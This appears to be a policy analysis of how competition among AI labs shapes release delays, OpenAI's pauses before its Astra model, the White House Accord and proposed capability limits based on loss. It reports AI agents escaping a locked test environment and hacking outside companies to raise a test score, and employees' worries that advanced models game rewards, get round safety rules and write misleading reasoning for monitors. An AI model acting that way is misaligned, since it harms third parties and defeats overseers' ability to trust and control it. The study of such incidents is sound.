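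President Trump had signed an executive order earlier in June that may make such delays routine. It directed federal agencies to set up a voluntary framework for labs to give the government a new model up to 30 days before its wider release. At the rates estimated from OpenRouter, a lab that held back a finished programming model for 30 days while its rivals didn't would lose roughly 22% to 29% of its starting share, but no lab would lose ground to another if they all waited equally long. A voluntary framework therefore works best when labs expect trouble if they stay out, as OpenAI had reason to in June.

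### OpenAI's pauses before Astra

OpenAI had a stronger reason of its own to slow down that summer. On 21 July, it disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. They were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Astra wasn't involved, but OpenAI's concerns about that model soon added to the delay:

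| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July, immediately after the breach | Stopped running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access |
| 7 August | Announced that it couldn't rule out "Critical" cyber abilities in Astra, and paused internal Astra work that fell short of new security standards |
| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for release, with its largest planned run still on hold |
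| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra "Critical" and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Gave the first organisations access |

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. A model can also learn to cheat for a higher score during this stage, as the agents in the July breach did.

OpenAI decided on these pauses itself. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) presents the August steps as an application of its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the slowdown possibly the first public case of a frontier lab slowing a model over cyber concerns.

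Anthropic didn't pause as OpenAI had. It said its own guardrails prevented the behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It then launched Fable 5.1 two days before Astra's preview. OpenAI had slowed down without any promise that its closest rival would do the same, though labs say they can't slow down without one.

The commercial effect of the two-week pause is hard to measure. If it delayed Astra's launch by two weeks, the OpenRouter rates imply a loss of about 11% to 15% of the model's starting share among programmers. But OpenAI had set no launch date when it announced the slowdown, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, so nobody outside the company can tell how late the model was. OpenAI also estimated that its new safety monitoring added roughly 20% to the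 computing cost of running the monitored models.

OpenAI seems to have used the pause well. In simulated tests based on the July breach, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into forbidden systems 56% of the time when its normal safeguards were off, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. These are OpenAI's own tests, and some of the improvement might have come without a pause.

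Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI would also limit Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a handful of partners. The company planned to extend access later to more people doing defensive work, and warned that Astra's safety checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate tasks.

However, OpenAI paused only after a public failure. In late September, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (recounted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Competition may have made OpenAI less careful before the breach, even though it was willing to stop afterwards.

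### Does holding back a release slow development?

Customers lose access when a lab withholds a model, but the lab's researchers can usually keep using it. The effect on development depends on whether the restriction also applies to training and internal use:

| Restriction | Who decided | Customers' access | Training | Use by the lab's own staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos, April | Anthropic | Selected partners only | No announced limit | No announced limit |
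| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | US government | None | No announced limit | None for foreign employees |
| GPT-5.6, June | OpenAI, at the government's request | About 20 companies | No announced limit | No announced limit |
| Astra, July to September | OpenAI | Later, with limits on cyber work | Two-week pause, longer for the largest run | Paused where security was too weak |
| Anthropic's next model, November | Anthropic | Not yet on sale | Pretraining at least six weeks late | 14-day wait before it can help improve later models |

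The April and June restrictions may have freed computing power for research, since a lab needs fewer chips to serve 20 companies than to serve the public. But limiting access also reduces revenue, which eventually leaves a lab with fewer chips, and having fewer users gives it less experience of how the model behaves. No lab has published enough information to show which effect was larger.

Labs have much stronger models than their customers do. Charts that Anthropic published in December include three unreleased models, dated August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the best model on sale, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Some gap is normal, because a lab needs time to test a new model and prepare it for customers. A gap that kept growing would be better evidence that labs were holding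 models back.

Internal models also speed up the work on their successors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speedup came from AI helping with the research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because publishing it might have helped other developers. Competition can therefore reduce what the public learns about safety even when an outside evaluator has seen the evidence.

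In early September, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 days of AI agent work for every human workday, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. OpenAI published that figure on the same day as an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who argued that no lab had solved alignment well enough to continue at full speed.

Longer gaps between internal use and release could make cooperation harder. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a lab that can hide its progress for longer has more to gain by secretly speeding up. If labs stopped releasing their best models, rivals would lose one of their main ways of seeing each other's progress. They would need another source of information, such as evaluators inside the companies.

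Anthropic has proposed publishing measures of how much research AI does, how well people oversee it and how the lab divides its computing power. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says independent evaluators will check these measures from inside the company. This would make it harder for Anthropic to speed up AI development in secret, but its rivals would have to publish the same information before Anthropic could trust them to slow down.

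On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and said no particular incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before using any new frontier model to improve future ones.

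These steps slow development directly, which a limited release does not. They are also better evidence of voluntary restraint than OpenAI's summer pauses, because neither a breach nor a government request prompted Anthropic to act. However, a lab can partly make up for a late start with better training methods, so the next model may be less than six weeks late.

### Staff who want some models kept inside

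Some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI want their companies to hold back much more. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two labs. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely.

They worried about two technical problems. More capable models are better at finding ways to earn rewards without doing the task properly, including by getting round safety rules. The most advanced models also reveal less of their reasoning, and sometimes write a misleading account of it for the people monitoring them. A lab can't solve either problem just by running another week of tests that depend on the model behaving honestly.

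Some of the employees thought the problems were fixable. Others wanted to keep future frontier models inside the labs, perhaps giving outsiders access only through products for particular fields such as science. A third group wanted to stop training new models.

Keeping a model internal would protect the public from criminals who might misuse it, but not from the model's own behaviour. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased. An Anthropic spokesperson similarly told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and added that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

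Employees also told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. The fear deserves some weight because employees know how their companies make decisions, but it concerns what executives might do. Mills doesn't describe a case in which executives overruled staff and released a model to keep customers. The sources are anonymous, and two dozen people can't show how common the view is among thousands of employees.

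### The White House Accord

If each lab fears losing customers by waiting, an agreement that binds them all might help. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of protection that companies should have:

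- Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and after release, and prevent it from hacking other systems
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that does the same
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems

Because the controls cover training, the accord applies even to models that customers never see. An auditor who reports to the board could also help safety staff whose warnings executives might otherwise ignore.

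But the accord creates no legal duties. According to Basu, Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Deutscher (2026) notes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that several of the measures already existed at the companies that signed. The companies agreed to meet regularly on safety standards, and the text leaves open the possibility of later laws.

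The accord also has no penalties and no limit on how fast labs develop, which is why it doesn't slow the race in Gan's model. None of the four layers sets a minimum testing period, so a lab could meet all its commitments and still shorten a test to match a rival's launch, unless its auditor or board objected. No Chinese lab signed, so the accord does little to address the worry that careful American labs will lose customers to cheaper Chinese models.

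### A shared limit on capability

Two months later, in OpenAI's statement of 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed "evolving limits" on how smart AI becomes relative to people. Labs would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the two men argued even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it far exceeded human understanding.

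Neither principle includes a figure. The education technologist Stephen Downes called the OpenAI statement a fancy way of saying there are no limits. A limit that labs can raise whenever they feel more confident would restrain them very little, unless someone else decides whether the safeguards are good enough.

Pachocki had already suggested a way to measure capability. During pretraining, a model gives a probability to each possible next token in a text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Its perplexity is e raised to the loss. Better models have lower loss and perplexity. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one-quarter has a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4.

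Under Pachocki's plan, labs would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements. Each would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Pachocki published OpenAI's figures, although he recognised that they would give competitors a clearer view of its progress.

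A limit based on loss has an advantage over one based on computing power, because labs keep finding ways to train better models with the same number of chips. According to 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train. A cap at that level would not have applied to most of them, including some that advanced the frontier.

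Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. But he thought a limit based on loss would have three drawbacks: loss misses much of what makes a model capable, labs could game it, and the limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

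OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but o3 scored 149 on a capability index and GPT-4o scored 127, largely because o3 had more reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) cites this example in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* and adds that labs could use the time before a limit rises to find better ways to train. A cap on loss alone could therefore steer labs towards the kind of training that worries the employees Mills interviewed.

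Another option is to limit the computing power that labs use to make models more capable, whatever the training method. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose counting doubtful cases as capability work, so that labs can't avoid the limit by relabelling their research. They would not count safety work or outside access to models, partly because outside access spreads power and information. A lab following their rule could keep selling models while developing new ones more slowly.

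None of these proposals would directly regulate when a lab releases a model. Labs can make several versions from one pretrained model, so a lab that had reached a shared loss limit could still rush each version into Copilot. The limit would remove some of the reward for being first with a much stronger model, but small differences between versions might then matter more to developers choosing from Copilot's menu.
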